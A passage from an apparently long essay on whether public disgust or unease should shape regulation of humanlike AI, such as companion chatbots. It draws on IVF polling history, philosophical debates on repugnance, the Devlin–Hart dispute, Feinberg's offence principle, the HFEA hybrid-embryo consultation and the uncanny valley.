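|---|---|---|
| 1969, American adults | More than half thought IVF, artificial insemination and surrogacy "against God's will" | Weber |
| August 1978, American adults | 60% in favour of IVF, 27% opposed; 53% would use it if they could not otherwise have a child | Ethics Advisory Board |
| August 1978, 1,501 American women | 52% approved, 24% disapproved, 24% were unsure | Ethics Advisory Board |
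| 1981, Australians | 77% supported IVF for infertile married couples | *Community attitudes to assisted reproductive technology* |
| 2001, Australians | 86% supported it | *Community attitudes to assisted reproductive technology* |
| 2013, American adults | 12% considered using IVF morally wrong | The Conversation |
| 2024, American adults | 82% called IVF morally acceptable, 10% morally wrong | Gallup |

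Nobody knows how far opinion of IVF moved between 1969 and 1978, because the polls in those years asked different questions. Weber calls the 1978 survey "the same poll," but the polling firm Harris conducted the earlier one and Gallup the later one. Harris's question covered three methods at once. Gallup explained the procedure, then asked people to choose between opposing it as "not natural" and favouring it because it would give a husband and wife a child they could not otherwise have. That wording probably increased support for IVF. None of these questions measured disgust.

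Some writers deny that there was a turnaround. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Happy Birthday Louise* says the public met Brown's birth with "fascination and approval," and accuses commentators of rewriting history to make opposition to cloning look temporary. Its account is fair for 1978 but leaves out the 1969 result.

Much of the early hostility to IVF came from experts. The Congressional Research Service's *Genetic Engineering* (1972), which covered IVF, found that the most vocal critics were biomedical researchers, ethicists and philosophers, and that the general public had not yet reacted in a concerted way. *Robert Edwards*, an account of the British scientist who helped develop IVF, describes "almost visceral reactions" against it in Britain's scientific and medical establishment. A regulator who distrusts the public's disgust and turns to experts may therefore find that some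 of them are disgusted too.

Many objectors in 1978 could also give reasons. In the survey of women, 63% wanted to hold IVF back until further testing had determined its effect on birth defects. That was a sensible worry about an untested procedure, and the births of healthy children gradually resolved it. Among the women who disapproved, 47% called IVF unnatural and 30% gave moral or religious reasons. The objection that IVF is unnatural seems to persuade far fewer people now.

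One specific objection has lasted much better. In 1978, 40% of the women said doctors should not be allowed to fertilize several eggs and discard all but one. In 2024, 43% of Americans thought it wrong to destroy frozen embryos created by IVF, even though only 10% thought IVF itself wrong. The two questions differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that people could come to accept a technology and still object to one way of using it. Similarly, people could come to accept companion chatbots in general and still object to those that beg users to stay.

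### What the list leaves out

Caplan's list has the opposite bias from Kass's model cases. Caplan chose practices that most people now accept, so his list cannot show how often disgust is right.

Clark and Fessler make this point against the sceptics, who they think dwell on disgust's failures. People also feel disgust at hypocrisy, betrayal, unfairness and racism, and defenders can add cruelty. Disgust once supported laws against interracial marriage, but people are now disgusted by those laws. Revulsion can also grow with knowledge. One reader of Caplan's post gave the example of industrial slaughterhouses, which repel people more once they learn what happens inside. *High and growing disapproval of sex-selection technology in Australia* reports that the share of Australians who strongly disapproved of using IVF to choose a child's sex rose from 31% in 2007 to 40% in 2016.

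These examples show that disgust can support good causes, but not that it helps people identify them. If disgust can support a ban on interracial marriage in one generation and condemn the ban in another, it may just follow the norms people already hold. Clark and Fessler largely accept this. They call disgust "norm-neutral" and reject Kass's view that it reveals objective moral facts. They value it because people who show disgust let others know they take a norm seriously. Grimacing at a racist joke is useful in this way, even though the grimace is no evidence that racism is wrong.

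A fair record of how reliable disgust is would count every new practice, including harmful ones that disgusted hardly anyone at first, such as smoking. For decades most people found smoking ordinary or even glamorous while it was killing smokers in large numbers, and campaigners made it widely disgusting only after researchers had established the danger. Nobody seems to have compiled such a record, so the historical cases show that disgust can go badly wrong, but not how often.

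### Who would bear the stigma

The American philosopher Martha Nussbaum argues in *Hiding from Humanity* (2004) that people first feel disgust at things such as excrement, corpses and decay, and then project the same foulness onto other human beings. Dominant groups have long used this projection to subordinate others, including Jews, women and gay men. She therefore gives disgust no positive role in law, though she allows one for anger. An angry person usually accuses somebody of a specific wrong, which others can check, whereas someone can find a group of people disgusting without accusing them of anything.

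This objection would hold even if disgust detected danger fairly well, because an accurate emotion could still lead people to treat others badly. Kelly makes a similar point in a note, where he grants that disgust might be a useful rule of thumb but thinks its false alarms and its tendency to dehumanize people outweigh the benefit. Times Higher Education's review of his 2011 book, *Yuck! The Nature and Moral Significance of Disgust*, highlights a finding from the book that brain areas associated with social interaction fail to activate when people find others disgusting.

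Clark and Fessler answer that the evidence tying disgust to dehumanization is limited, and that critics overlook the other emotions involved in atrocities. They also quote the legal scholar Dan Kahan, who argued in 1998 that liberals who give up disgust declare a "unilateral cease-fire" while their opponents will keep using it. Kahan wanted to direct disgust at cruelty and unjust hierarchy, and he saw hate-crime laws as a way to do that.

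May's findings make the history Nussbaum describes harder to explain, since an emotion that barely affects moral judgement should not have done so much damage. Disgust may have done the damage by affecting behaviour instead. A person can believe a neighbour has equal rights and still refuse to eat at the same table. May thinks the two objections are strongest together.

Users of companion chatbots are the people most exposed to stigma over humanlike AI. Contempt can hurt a widower who talks to a chatbot every evening, even if it cannot hurt the chatbot. IVF is a precedent, because the Brown family received vicious hate mail after their daughter's birth. Many of the women in the 1978 survey objected to certain users more than to the procedure. While 85% thought IVF should be available to married couples who could not otherwise have children, only 11% thought it should be available to lesbians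 or homosexuals.

The comparison with race or sexuality is limited because people choose to use a companion chatbot, most can stop, and users have no history of subordination as a group. Still, many users are probably lonely already, and contempt is unlikely to help them find human company. It could also hide the dependence that worries regulators, since a user who is ashamed of an AI partner has good reason not to mention it to a doctor or a sister who might notice the signs.

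How much Nussbaum's objection matters to a regulator depends on whom a rule burdens. Her objection has little force against a rule that forbids companion chatbots to plead with departing users, because that rule restricts the companies that make the chatbots and implies nothing shameful about the users. The objection would have much more force against a law that punished people for having an AI partner, or a public campaign that ridiculed them.

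## The case that disgust should start an inquiry but not settle it

Most of these objections concern what happens when people act directly on disgust, by banning a practice or shunning those who take part in it. Mistaken disgust does much less damage if it only prompts an inquiry. Several philosophers have therefore argued that disgust should start an inquiry but not settle it, though they disagree about why it should start one.

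### Repugnance checked by reflection

The philosophers McConnell and Kennett (2016), in *Reasons, Reflection, and Repugnance*, also ask how Kass could tell wise repugnance from any other kind. Kass accepts that we should set aside our horror at cutting into a body when the purpose is surgery, yet he treats repugnance at cloning as authoritative and never explains how to tell the two cases apart.

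McConnell and Kennett base their answer on the philosopher Karen Jones's distinction between following reasons and being able to think about them. A shark's instincts lead it to suitable prey most of the time, but it keeps taking bait from hooks because it cannot ask whether the bait is really prey. People can question their reactions in this way. A trainee surgeon, for example, learns to discount disgust at blood because it has no bearing on whether the operation will help, and eventually stops feeling it. On this view, people should trust their disgust only where reflection and experience have already corrected it, and nobody has had time to do that for a new technology. McConnell and Kennett conclude that repugnance may still be a reason for caution but lacks the authority "to end the conversation."

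The shark's mistake is to be attracted, so a lonely user charmed by a chatbot's affection resembles the shark more than a person who recoils does. The demand for reflection therefore applies at least as much to people who like these products.

In Scientific American's *Disgust Can Be Morally Valuable*, Charlie Kurth, another philosopher, doubts that people can retrain disgust in the way the surgeon example suggests. He thinks disgust is a fitting response to some real wrongs, such as hypocrisy and exploitation, but that it barely changes with practice. Medical students who spend months dissecting corpses become less disgusted by cold bodies, but touching the warm body of someone who has just died disgusts them as much as before. Kurth thinks people can instead learn to control disgust with if-then plans such as "If I see blood, I'll adopt the perspective of a physician." Studies support this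 technique for blood and other bodily fluids, but nobody had tested it on moral disgust when he wrote. If he is right, regulators need a check on disgust that works even if neither their own disgust nor the public's becomes more accurate.

### Disgust as a message to other people

Clark and Fessler, who value disgust as a way of showing disapproval, argue that it is less risky than anger, because grimacing and backing away is less likely to start a fight than confronting an offender. The grimace can also end pluralistic ignorance, in which many people privately object to something but each wrongly assumes that the others don't mind. A parent who is uneasy about a toy that begs a child to stay may say nothing until another parent grimaces.

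Plakias (2017), in *The response model of moral disgust*, goes further and denies that disgust is evidence of wrongness for the person who feels it. May raised the possibility that condemnation comes before disgust. Plakias thinks it does, and that the disgust then discourages people from copying the behaviour. The order is still disputed, and *What Does Disgust Have to Do With Moral Judgment?* (2025), a review, tries to reconcile conflicting findings. But even on Plakias's account, an onlooker who sees someone's disgust learns that this person thinks someone has broken a norm. A regulator can likewise learn from public disgust that people think a company has broken a norm, and it must then find out which norm and whether that norm is worth defending.

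Plakias thinks disgust is most fitting where a violation is likely to spread because no authority punishes it. Failing to recycle, for instance, spreads more easily in a town that has no rules about it. She says the law has not caught up with cloning or lab-grown meat, and the same seems true of companion chatbots. If a clingy chatbot keeps one company's users online longer, competitors have a reason to build clingy chatbots too.

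In *Disgust as Heuristic*, the philosopher Robert William Fischer criticizes an earlier version of Plakias's theory. He points out that plenty of bad behaviour, such as hiding tips from the tax office or taking office supplies home, spreads easily and disgusts hardly anyone. Plakias replies that rules and penalties already keep much bad behaviour from spreading. This doesn't work well for hidden tips, which are easy to get away with. Her theory may explain what disgust is good for, but a regulator could not use it to predict which practices will provoke disgust.

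### A procedure in four steps

None of these writers sets out a method for regulators, but the middle position implies one:

1. Identify the feature that triggers the reaction.
2. Ask what harm that feature would signal.
3. Look for that harm by means that do not rely on anyone's disgust.
4. Keep, narrow or drop the concern, depending on the findings.

Suppose a companion chatbot answers "goodnight" with "You're leaving already? I'll be so lonely," and people who see screenshots find this repellent. They might be reacting to the claimed feeling or to the pressure to stay. An investigator could test which by showing people altered versions. "I'll be lonely, but sleep well" still claims a feeling but removes most of the pressure, while a plain notice reading "Leave now and lose today's rewards" pressures people without claiming any feeling. If people recoil only when the chatbot claims to be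 lonely, a regulator who responded with a rule against pressure would have misread their disgust.

Pressure and a chatbot's claims of loneliness could do different kinds of harm. Pressure might keep users talking for longer than they want to. Claims of loneliness might make them feel guilty and, over months, lead to emotional dependence, in which they put the chatbot ahead of their friends. Or there may be no harm that anyone can name, and people may just find it odd for a machine to talk this way. The investigator should write down what each harm would look like before collecting data, because otherwise almost any bad news about lonely people could seem to confirm the worry.

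To test for harm, investigators could randomly assign users to a chatbot that protests when they say goodbye or one that says goodnight. Researchers have begun to run experiments on such farewells. Investigators could measure how long users stay after first saying goodbye, and ask them the next day whether they were glad they stayed. Over several months, they could record how often users see friends and whether they try to cut down and fail. Longer conversations alone would not show harm, because people also stay for company they enjoy. Users' disgust at the protest should not count as a finding either, because that would be using the reaction to confirm itself.

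If users stay longer with the version of the chatbot that protests when they try to leave, regret doing so and see less of their friends, the regulator should keep the concern, which now rests on those findings. If the effect appears only among teenagers, or only when the chatbot blames the user for leaving, the regulator should narrow the concern to those cases. If a trial large enough to detect a serious harm finds none, the regulator should drop the concern.

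Dropping a concern may be difficult, because disgust doesn't always respond to reassurance. Clark and Fessler cite an experiment in which people found the same smell unpleasant or not depending on whether they believed it came from dirty socks or Parmesan cheese. But Plakias describes another in which people were reluctant to drink juice after a sterile cockroach had been dipped in it. Screenshots of the chatbot might still repel people after a trial had cleared it. A regulator that follows the procedure has to accept this in advance, or it will end up letting disgust settle the question.

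The four steps do not determine what a company may do during the inquiry. This hardly matters for goodbye protests, because a company can switch them off for six months and restore them later. It would matter much more if the suspect feature were a companion's declarations of love. Removing those could distress users who are attached to the companion, so the regulator would need some evidence of harm before acting even temporarily.

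### When agreement adds weight

Regulators should still take all of these steps when millions of people share a reaction. McConnell and Kennett argue that majorities have been wrong before, as they were about interracial marriage. They also quote Viscount Helmsley, who shared a common revulsion at militant suffragettes and told the House of Commons in 1912 that their conduct was "little short of nauseating and disgusting to the whole sex."

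Agreement is good evidence when people's errors are independent, meaning that whatever misleads one person is unlikely to mislead the next. Suppose a product has a 20% chance of being harmful, or odds of 1 to 4, and three people recoil from it. Each is twice as likely to recoil from a harmful product as from a harmless one. If their errors are independent, the odds double three times, to 2 to 1, and the chance of harm rises to 67%. If two of them are copying the third, the odds double only once, to 1 to 2, and the chance of harm rises to 33%.

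Polling more people does not remove an error they share. Suppose that 30% of harmless products have some feature, such as an odd voice, that repels nearly everyone. A majority of the public will then recoil from at least 30% of harmless products. Even if a majority also recoils from every harmful product, this reaction is at most about 3.3 times (1 divided by 0.3) as likely for a harmful product as for a harmless one. If a product had a 20% chance of being harmful before the poll, a majority's recoil can raise that chance to at most about 45%.

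People who recoil from humanlike AI may well share sources of error, since many have seen the same films about murderous machines and the same alarming screenshots. If Clark and Fessler are right that showing disgust helps to recruit others, people will also catch the reaction from each other. This makes disgust useful for ending pluralistic ignorance, but it also means that when a reaction spreads quickly online, its spread shows that it is popular and is only weak evidence of anything else. Pollsters can reduce the copying by asking people privately, before they have seen how anyone else responded.

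Agreement is stronger evidence when groups with different backgrounds and experience object to the same feature. Suppose that people who have never used a companion chatbot, people who have happily used one for a year, and nurses in care homes all object to goodbye protests. The happy users are used to the chatbot, so strangeness can't explain their reaction, and people who have never tried one can't be regretting a bad experience. The most likely explanation is then something about the protests themselves. If the newcomers instead dislike the voice, the users dislike the price and only the nurses dislike the protests, the groups don't agree on anything. Even very different groups may also share some errors, including the tendency to false alarms that all human disgust seems to have.

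### What only a feeling might detect

Kass's defenders have a serious objection. If people sometimes feel repugnance at a wrong that nobody can put into words, a procedure that requires someone to name the harm will discard exactly the cases in which repugnance is most needed.

McConnell and Kennett present some good evidence for this objection before they answer it. In an example from the philosopher Nomy Arpaly, a student named Emily is sure she should finish her chemistry doctorate, but the work makes her restless and sad. She quits, thinking herself lazy and irrational, and only later understands that the programme never suited her. Mark Twain's Huckleberry Finn believes he ought to turn in Jim, who has escaped from slavery. He can't think of one reason to help Jim, but does so anyway out of compassion. In one experiment, people who thought carefully about which of five artworks to choose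 were more likely to regret their choice than people the experimenters had distracted. Feelings may sometimes take in more information than deliberate thought can.

McConnell and Kennett answer by changing the end of Emily's story. Suppose she later realizes that she was unhappy because she had absorbed the idea that chemistry is not for women, and she regrets quitting. She would have felt exactly the same on the day she left, so she could not have known from the feeling whether quitting was a mistake. The happy ending in the original story therefore does not show that she was wise to follow it. They add that experts rely on intuition, but only after long practice and reflection, and can usually explain the problem and catch their own mistakes.

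Huck's case is harder for them, because most readers think he was right to trust his feeling at the time. But it does not count against the procedure. An investigator who started from Huck's compassion would not need Huck to explain it, and could ask Jim instead. The four steps require somebody to find a reason eventually, but it need not be the person who has the feeling. The inquiry exists largely because that person may be unable to give one.

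The objection is stronger against the second step, which asks about harm and so seems to assume that a harmless practice cannot be wrong. A defender of Kass could reasonably reject that assumption. The step should therefore also cover wrongs such as deceit or exploitation, which people can assess by argument when there is no injury to measure. Some repugnance will still remain for which nobody, after a long search, can name a harm or a wrong.

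Fischer sensibly treats disgust as a rule of thumb: if something disgusts us and we would not do it, it is wrong. How far we should trust the rule depends on its record in the area concerned. In his example, a man called Steve is disgusted by various sexual practices but finds, in case after case, no good reason to condemn them, so he should stop trusting his disgust about sex. He is also disgusted by dog fighting and factory farming, and easily finds good reasons to condemn them. When he then feels disgust at slaughter on a well-run family farm and can't say why, he may trust the feeling for a while. If no reason ever turns up, he should stop trusting it.

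It is hard to decide which area a case belongs to. Disgust at new technology has a poor record, and Fischer sees no wisdom in repugnance at cloning. Disgust at people who fake affection to exploit the lonely probably has a much better record. A chatbot that begs its user to stay could belong to either area. The first step of the procedure helps here, because there is more reason to be patient with people who are reacting to the begging than with people who are reacting to the machine.

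### Whether disgust sets the agenda badly

Sceptics make the opposite complaint, that if the later inquiry settles the question, disgust only determines what gets investigated, and is a poor way to choose. In *Against the Yuck Factor* (2014), Kelly and Morar argue that disgust is not fit for any moral or social work "whatsoever," which would presumably include choosing what to investigate. In *The Negative Side of Disgust*, Giner-Sorolla and Harris suggest that moral anger may be a better guide to objectionable behaviour.

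Some evidence supports this preference for anger. Clark and Fessler describe an experiment that varied separately whether a person wanted to cause harm and whether harm resulted. Disgust was associated with the desire to harm, and anger with the harm itself. A regulator concerned about injured users should therefore pay more attention to angry complaints than to disgusted ones. But this anger comes after somebody has been hurt. Disgust at apparent bad intentions could provide a useful earlier warning if the intentions were real. With a chatbot they may not be, since people can read malice into a clumsy sentence that nobody at the company planned.

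The sceptics are right that the inquiry is what justifies a rule, but choosing what to investigate also matters. Police follow up anonymous tips that could never support a conviction, and a tip line is worth running if it leads them to more crimes than they would otherwise find. Disgust has to meet the same standard. Suppose that 20 of 100 products are harmful and a regulator can examine only ten. If it chose at random, it would find two harmful ones on average. If people recoil from 80% of the harmful products and 20% of the harmless ones, ten products chosen from those that repel people would include about five harmful ones. If people instead recoil from 40% of the harmful products and 60% of the harmless ones, the ten would include only one or two, and the regulator would do better to choose at random.

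McConnell and Kennett say that repugnance should always prompt further reflection. That is good advice for an individual, who can reflect with little effort, but a regulator that investigates one product has fewer inspectors for the rest. Companies could also exploit a regulator that relied only on disgust by making their most manipulative products charming. A regulator can guard against this by reserving some inspections for products that nobody complains about, especially those that people use for hours every day.

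## The case that public aversion counts on democratic grounds

On the democratic view, citizens may act on their aversion even if it never helps inspectors find a harmful product. In 1968 Vermont passed a law against roadside billboards, largely because people preferred the scenery, and nobody had to show that billboards injured anyone. Perhaps voters can make a similar choice about machines that act like people. If so, their aversion counts as a preference, regardless of how well it distinguishes harmful products from harmless ones.

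Unlike a billboard, a humanlike AI can be someone's companion, so restricting it can intrude on private life. The best-known dispute over how far the law may enforce such preferences in private life took place in Britain in 1959.

### Devlin and Hart

In 1957, a British government committee under John Wolfenden recommended that sex between consenting men in private should no longer be a crime. It reasoned that some private immorality is "not the law's business." The English judge Patrick Devlin attacked that reasoning in *The Enforcement of Morals* (1959), although he favoured the reform itself, according to Lee in *Radio, The Listener and The Times*.

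Devlin thinks that a society needs shared ideas about right and wrong as much as it needs a government, and that it can fall apart without them. He concludes that it may suppress immorality for the same reason it suppresses treason. A man who gets drunk at home every night may be no concern of the law, but if half the population did the same, society could step in, and no one can say in advance how many drinkers would justify this. An official worried about companion chatbots could similarly argue that a widower who spends his evenings with one is no one else's concern, but that if half the country's adults did the same, life would change for everyone.

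Devlin thinks a law against a practice needs "a real feeling of reprobation" behind it, not just a majority's dislike. He takes disgust as a good sign of that feeling if the disgust is "deeply felt and not manufactured." He says society cannot do without "intolerance, indignation, and disgust" because they are the forces behind the moral law. But lawmakers also need a deliberate judgement that the practice injures society. He treats a moral judgement as society's if any twelve jurors drawn at random could be expected to agree on it after discussion.

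This is a demanding standard. If 61% of the public objects to something, as the British survey found for chatbots that express joy or loneliness, the chance that twelve randomly chosen jurors all object before they start talking is about 1 in 380 (0.61^12). For an even chance of unanimity, about 94% of the public would have to object. Discussion might lead the jurors to agree, but they might agree not to object.

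Devlin adds that the law should be slow to act on any new moral question, because the indignation may fade within a generation, and repealing the law then looks like approval of the practice. For example, clinics now routinely inseminate women with sperm from donors other than their husbands, which a 1959 proposal mentioned in his lecture would have made a crime.

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart replied on BBC radio that July, and at greater length in his 1963 book, *Law, Liberty, and Morality*. Lee writes that the comparison with treason outraged Hart because treason, unlike private sex, has public aims and consequences. Hart had also known Alan Turing, the wartime codebreaker, who killed himself after being convicted under the old law.

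Hart distinguishes positive morality, the morality a group actually shares, from critical morality, the general principles people use to criticize it. A rule's popularity shows only that it is part of positive morality. Some societies have condemned and punished association between white and non-white people, and their agreement did not settle whether they were right. Hart also doubts that a society may do whatever it needs to survive, since a society devoted to persecuting a minority might be better dissolved.

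Hart's argument is stronger. Devlin says that loosening moral bonds is often the first stage of a society's disintegration, but he names no society that disintegrated this way. England and Wales legalized private sex between men over 21 in 1967 and did not disintegrate. But Hart objects to legal coercion, and many government decisions about AI coerce nobody. If a town's residents don't want a humanoid robot at the library's front desk, the council can decline to buy one without taking away any citizen's freedom.

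### Mill's harm principle and Feinberg's principle on offence

Hart was defending a version of the philosopher John Stuart Mill's harm principle, which holds that the state may use force against an adult only to prevent harm to others. Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that an opinion about conduct without reasons behind it is only one person's preference, and that if the only reason is that other people feel the same, it is still only many people's preference. Under this principle, people who find AI partners repellent may say so and may avoid those who have them, but may not use the law to stop them.

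Mill did allow the state to forbid some harmless acts when people do them in public. The American philosopher Joel Feinberg turned this exception into a theory in *Offense to Others* (1985). He describes a bus ride on which passengers eat vomit, mutilate a corpse and have sex, all without injuring anyone. Simpson (2018), in *Regulating Offense, Nurturing Offense*, explains that Feinberg sees such acts as nuisances, like a piercing noise. They seize the attention of people who cannot reasonably leave, which makes those people less free. Feinberg therefore holds that preventing serious offence is always a good reason to prohibit an act, though other reasons may outweigh it.

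Feinberg's test weighs the seriousness of the offence against the reasonableness of the conduct. Offence is more serious when it is intense and widespread, and less so when people can easily avoid it or chose to expose themselves to it. Conduct has a stronger claim to protection when it matters a great deal to the person doing it, is useful to society, or could not take place where it would cause less offence, and a weaker claim when it is done out of spite.

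Feinberg's test gives almost no weight to disgust at a companion app on a stranger's phone, because nobody else has to see the app and the offence comes from the "bare knowledge" that somebody uses it. Hart had explained that if such offence counted, people would be free to do only what nobody seriously objected to. The app may also matter a great deal to its user. The test therefore protects private use even if 90% of the public finds it revolting. It offers less protection to the app's advertising, because a commuter cannot easily get away from a carriage full of posters for an AI friend, and a city could restrict the posters without restricting the app.

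Whether public unease justifies restricting a humanoid robot depends on where the robot is. Someone who dislikes a robot handing out leaflets on a wide pavement can cross the road. A patient in a hospital waiting room cannot leave without missing an appointment, and the hospital could probably use a touchscreen or an obviously mechanical robot instead. Both facts favour a rule. But the unease is presumably mild compared with the offence in Feinberg's bus examples, and he thinks the balance must strongly favour prohibition before the state makes conduct a crime. A duty to offer patients a human receptionist would be easier to justify than a ban on the robot. The case against restricting a robot that carries a disabled person's shopping is stronger still, because its owner may have no other way to get to the shops.

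*Rethinking the Offense Principle* (Simester and von Hirsch 2002) objects that Feinberg does not ask whether people have good reason to take offence. The two legal theorists argue that his test would let a state ban begging if enough people found it irritating enough, even though beggars may have no other income. They call this "aesthetic majoritarianism." A stranger's garish orange tie may annoy everyone who sees it, but wearing it wrongs nobody. They would also require that the conduct wrong someone, for example by insulting them or forcing another person's intimate life on them. By that standard, giving a robot an eerie face would not be wrong, but programming it to flirt with people stuck in a queue might be.

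Their argument is persuasive for criminal law, where the state, by convicting someone, tells him and everyone else that he did wrong, but less so for a rule about where a company may station its robots. Such a rule need not condemn anyone, and taste may be reason enough for it, as it was for Vermont's ban on billboards.

Brubaker, who reviewed Feinberg's book in 1986, objects from the opposite side. He says that someone appalled that people mutilate corpses in private will not be persuaded by hearing that liberals, by definition, cannot act on that feeling, and may decide instead that liberalism is wrong. This is a fair point, and it means the test cannot settle the dispute over private use. Feinberg gives liberty great weight from the start, and people who put more weight on a common way of life will judge the same facts differently.

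### Raw and considered opinion

If public opinion is to count, lawmakers have to choose between raw opinion, which is what people say when a pollster first asks, and considered opinion, which is what they say after learning what a practice is for, what the alternatives are and what its critics think. Devlin's jurors agree only after discussion, so even he was asking for something closer to considered opinion.

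Time alone does not turn one into the other. Simpson distinguishes raw offence, an immediate aversion, from "processed" offence, in which people replay the event and brood on it. He argues that laws against offence can encourage people to make a habit of taking it, and so produce more of the feeling they were meant to reduce.

Britain made a serious attempt to collect considered opinion in 2007. Human eggs were scarce, so researchers wanted to use animal eggs, replacing the nucleus with one from a human cell. The resulting embryo would be less than 0.1% animal, and they could take stem cells from it. Existing law already restricted mixing human and animal eggs and sperm, and those limits "reflected public disquiet," according to the Select Committee on Science and Technology's *Extract from Review of the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act*. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority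 (HFEA), which licenses embryo research, consulted the public before deciding.

Part of the consultation was a poll of about 2,000 people in July 2007. *What Does the British Public Think About Human-Animal Hybrid Embryos?* gives the results, along with those of later polls:

| Poll | What the question described | In favour | Opposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| HFEA, July 2007 | Research on human embryos | 56% | 22% |
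| HFEA, July 2007 | Creating human embryos for research | 45% | 30% |
| HFEA, July 2007 | Creating embryos with a little animal material, purely for research | 35% | 48% |
| HFEA, July 2007 | The same, with Parkinson's and motor neurone disease named | 61% | 25% |
| Populus, April 2008 | Hybrid embryos, with a claim that they will help scientists understand Parkinson's and Alzheimer's | 50% | 30% |

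Naming two diseases in the question raised support by 26 percentage points. Both answers came from the same poll and nobody had deliberated in between, so the rise doesn't show that people overcame their disgust once they understood the purpose. Another poll from April 2008, which named no diseases, found 67% opposed, and opposition reached 70% when a pollster mentioned alternatives to hybrid embryos. In both cases, hearing one side's best argument had changed people's raw opinion. Newspaper readers were also more likely to hear the case for hybrids. *UK National Newspaper* found that 45% of the items it analysed favoured hybrids and 20% opposed them.

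The poll also asked people why the research concerned them. The HFEA's summary of the results, *United Kingdom* (2007), reports that 49% were worried about what scientists might do next, 47% thought the research was meddling with nature, and 41% feared that somebody would illegally put such an embryo into a woman or an animal. A regulator can address the first and last of these worries by inspecting laboratories and limiting licences. It is not clear what would satisfy the people who object to meddling with nature.

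The HFEA's discussion groups came closer to considered opinion. Participedia's *Public Consultation on Human-Animal Embryos for Research* describes two-hour sessions with 104 people in six cities, after which 44 of them spent a full day questioning experts who disagreed with one another. At first, many disliked the mixing of human and animal material and talked about "monsters." By the end, most thought the chance to study serious diseases outweighed this aversion, though they still had some concerns and wanted strict regulation. Participedia gives no percentages for this change. The HFEA helped to draft the handouts, and each table had a young scientist to answer questions, so the sessions may have favoured the research. In September 2007 the HFEA decided to allow the research in principle, provided that each applicant could show that the project was necessary and desirable.

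A similar exercise on companion chatbots would introduce people to contented users and users who had become dependent, and show them designs that provide company without declarations of love. Telling people about a benefit may change fewer minds than it did with embryos. Most respondents to the AI Security Institute's survey opposed even AI relationships that might ease loneliness, though that is a less dramatic benefit than treating Parkinson's.

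Such exercises are expensive. The HFEA's had a budget of £140,000, and only 44 people completed both stages. Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, tested a method that could include far more people, in which an AI agent interviews a person and then speaks for them in a discussion with other agents. They asked 746 Americans to help divide budgets among AI safety priorities, using three methods, and to rate their satisfaction with each method out of 10. Joining the discussion themselves, with AI agents as the only other speakers, scored 7.6. Having an agent represent them scored 6.9, and giving their views to a single AI model that then decided alone scored 6.1. When the researchers asked people to compare being represented by an agent with a discussion among humans, opinion split evenly.

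These ratings show that people liked the process, not that it improved their opinions. A campaign group could also exploit the process. In 5,947 simulated discussions, agents instructed to write longer messages or to cooperate less had more influence on the outcome, while instructions to argue more analytically made no significant difference. Questions about humanlike AI raise a further difficulty, because people with positive attitudes towards AI were more satisfied with every version, and those who saw their agent as more humanlike were keener to let it represent them. Citizens who recoil from humanlike AI are probably the least likely to want one to speak for them, so a government that wants to hear from them should pay for the workshops.

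### Majorities and other people's intimate lives

Even in the best workshop, a majority makes rules for a minority. Most people who would vote against AI partners don't want one, so they would lose nothing from a ban, while a user could lose the main source of affection in his life. Deliberation doesn't protect him either. Devlin asked his audience to consider homosexuality "calmly and dispassionately," and said that if society still found its mere presence an offence, he did not see how anyone could deny society the right to eradicate it. A jury in 1959 might well have agreed with him after discussion.

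A defender of the democratic view can reply that lawmakers need only regulate the product, leaving adults free to talk to whatever they like. The Wolfenden Committee treated prostitution similarly. It proposed to leave the sale of sex legal, drive soliciting off the streets as a nuisance, and keep the laws against brothel-keepers and others who profited, because it thought these people exploited human weakness.

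Devlin thought this last step conceded the argument. All sexual immorality exploits somebody's weakness, he said, so a law against exploiting weakness could cover almost anything. It could also cover commerce, since ordinary businesses profit from customers who cannot stop. Mill had been unsure whether the state could punish the keeper of a gambling house while leaving the gambler free. He saw force in the arguments on both sides and declined to decide.

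The reply works for some design rules but not others, depending on what users want. Someone who types "goodnight" wants to leave, so a rule against the chatbot pleading with them to stay takes away nothing they asked for. But people who pay for a romantic companion are paying for it to say it loves them. A law that forbids companies to offer this restricts those customers almost as much as a ban on use would, even though it leaves them legally free to use such a companion.

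Lawmakers could require companies to turn off, by default, features that some users want but most of the public dislikes, and let adults turn them on. The majority would then decide how the product first behaves with a new user, and a user who wants the AI to say it loves him would have to change a setting. This would not satisfy people who are appalled that anyone wants such a thing, but they object merely to knowing that others use the feature, which is a poor reason to restrict what another adult does at home.

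## Whether the reaction is disgust, unease or moral conviction

A majority could dislike humanlike AI without sharing the same feeling about it, and the positions in this debate depend on different feelings. Kelly's evolutionary argument against disgust doesn't apply to people who are frightened. Kass's argument requires that people have sensed a violation, and Devlin's requires settled moral condemnation rather than momentary unease. Psychologists have tried to distinguish these reactions, but most of their studies used pictures, written stories or other technologies instead of a working chatbot.

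### The uncanny valley

In 1970 Masahiro Mori, a robotics professor at the Tokyo Institute of Technology, published an essay on humanlike robots in *Energy*, a magazine from the oil company Esso (Kageki, *An Uncanny Mind*, 2012). He proposed that people like robots more as the robots become more humanlike, but only up to a point. When the likeness is close but imperfect, they like the robots much less, and their liking recovers only as the likeness becomes complete. Mori drew this as a graph, and the dip in the curve is the uncanny valley.

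Popular Science's *Original Paper Discussing “Uncanny Valley” Now Available in English* (2012) explains one of Mori's examples, an artificial limb that someone may take for a real one. When the person notices the mistake, the limb feels eerie and they lose any affinity for it. In the authorized English translation of Mori's essay, *The Uncanny Valley* (2012), the editor describes this loss of affinity as a shift from empathy to "revulsion," which suggests disgust, whereas "uncanny" suggests something closer to fear.

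Mori proposed a hypothesis and gave advice to designers. According to MacDorman (2025), in *Chikamatsu, Mori, and the uncanny valley*, he thought that only humanoid robots, which have a roughly human shape but are plainly machines, could win affection without risking the drop. *No Place for Robots* criticizes people for now treating the idea almost as a law of nature, and counts more than ten thousand articles and chapters in English that mention it. Mori's examples also included corpses and zombies. *A review of empirical evidence on different uncanny valley hypotheses* points out that these mix human likeness with other factors. People have reasons to recoil from a corpse that are unrelated to how human it looks.

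### Disease, confusion or strangeness

If the uncanny valley exists because almost-human faces look diseased, it is a form of disgust, and the sceptics' arguments apply to it. On this account, pale skin or a wandering eye on a lifelike robot resembles a symptom, so people keep away. *A reappraisal of the uncanny valley* cites some support for this, including a study in which disgust explained a significant part of how eerie people found a figure. Macaques are also averse to moderately realistic pictures of other macaques, which suggests that the reaction is evolutionarily old.

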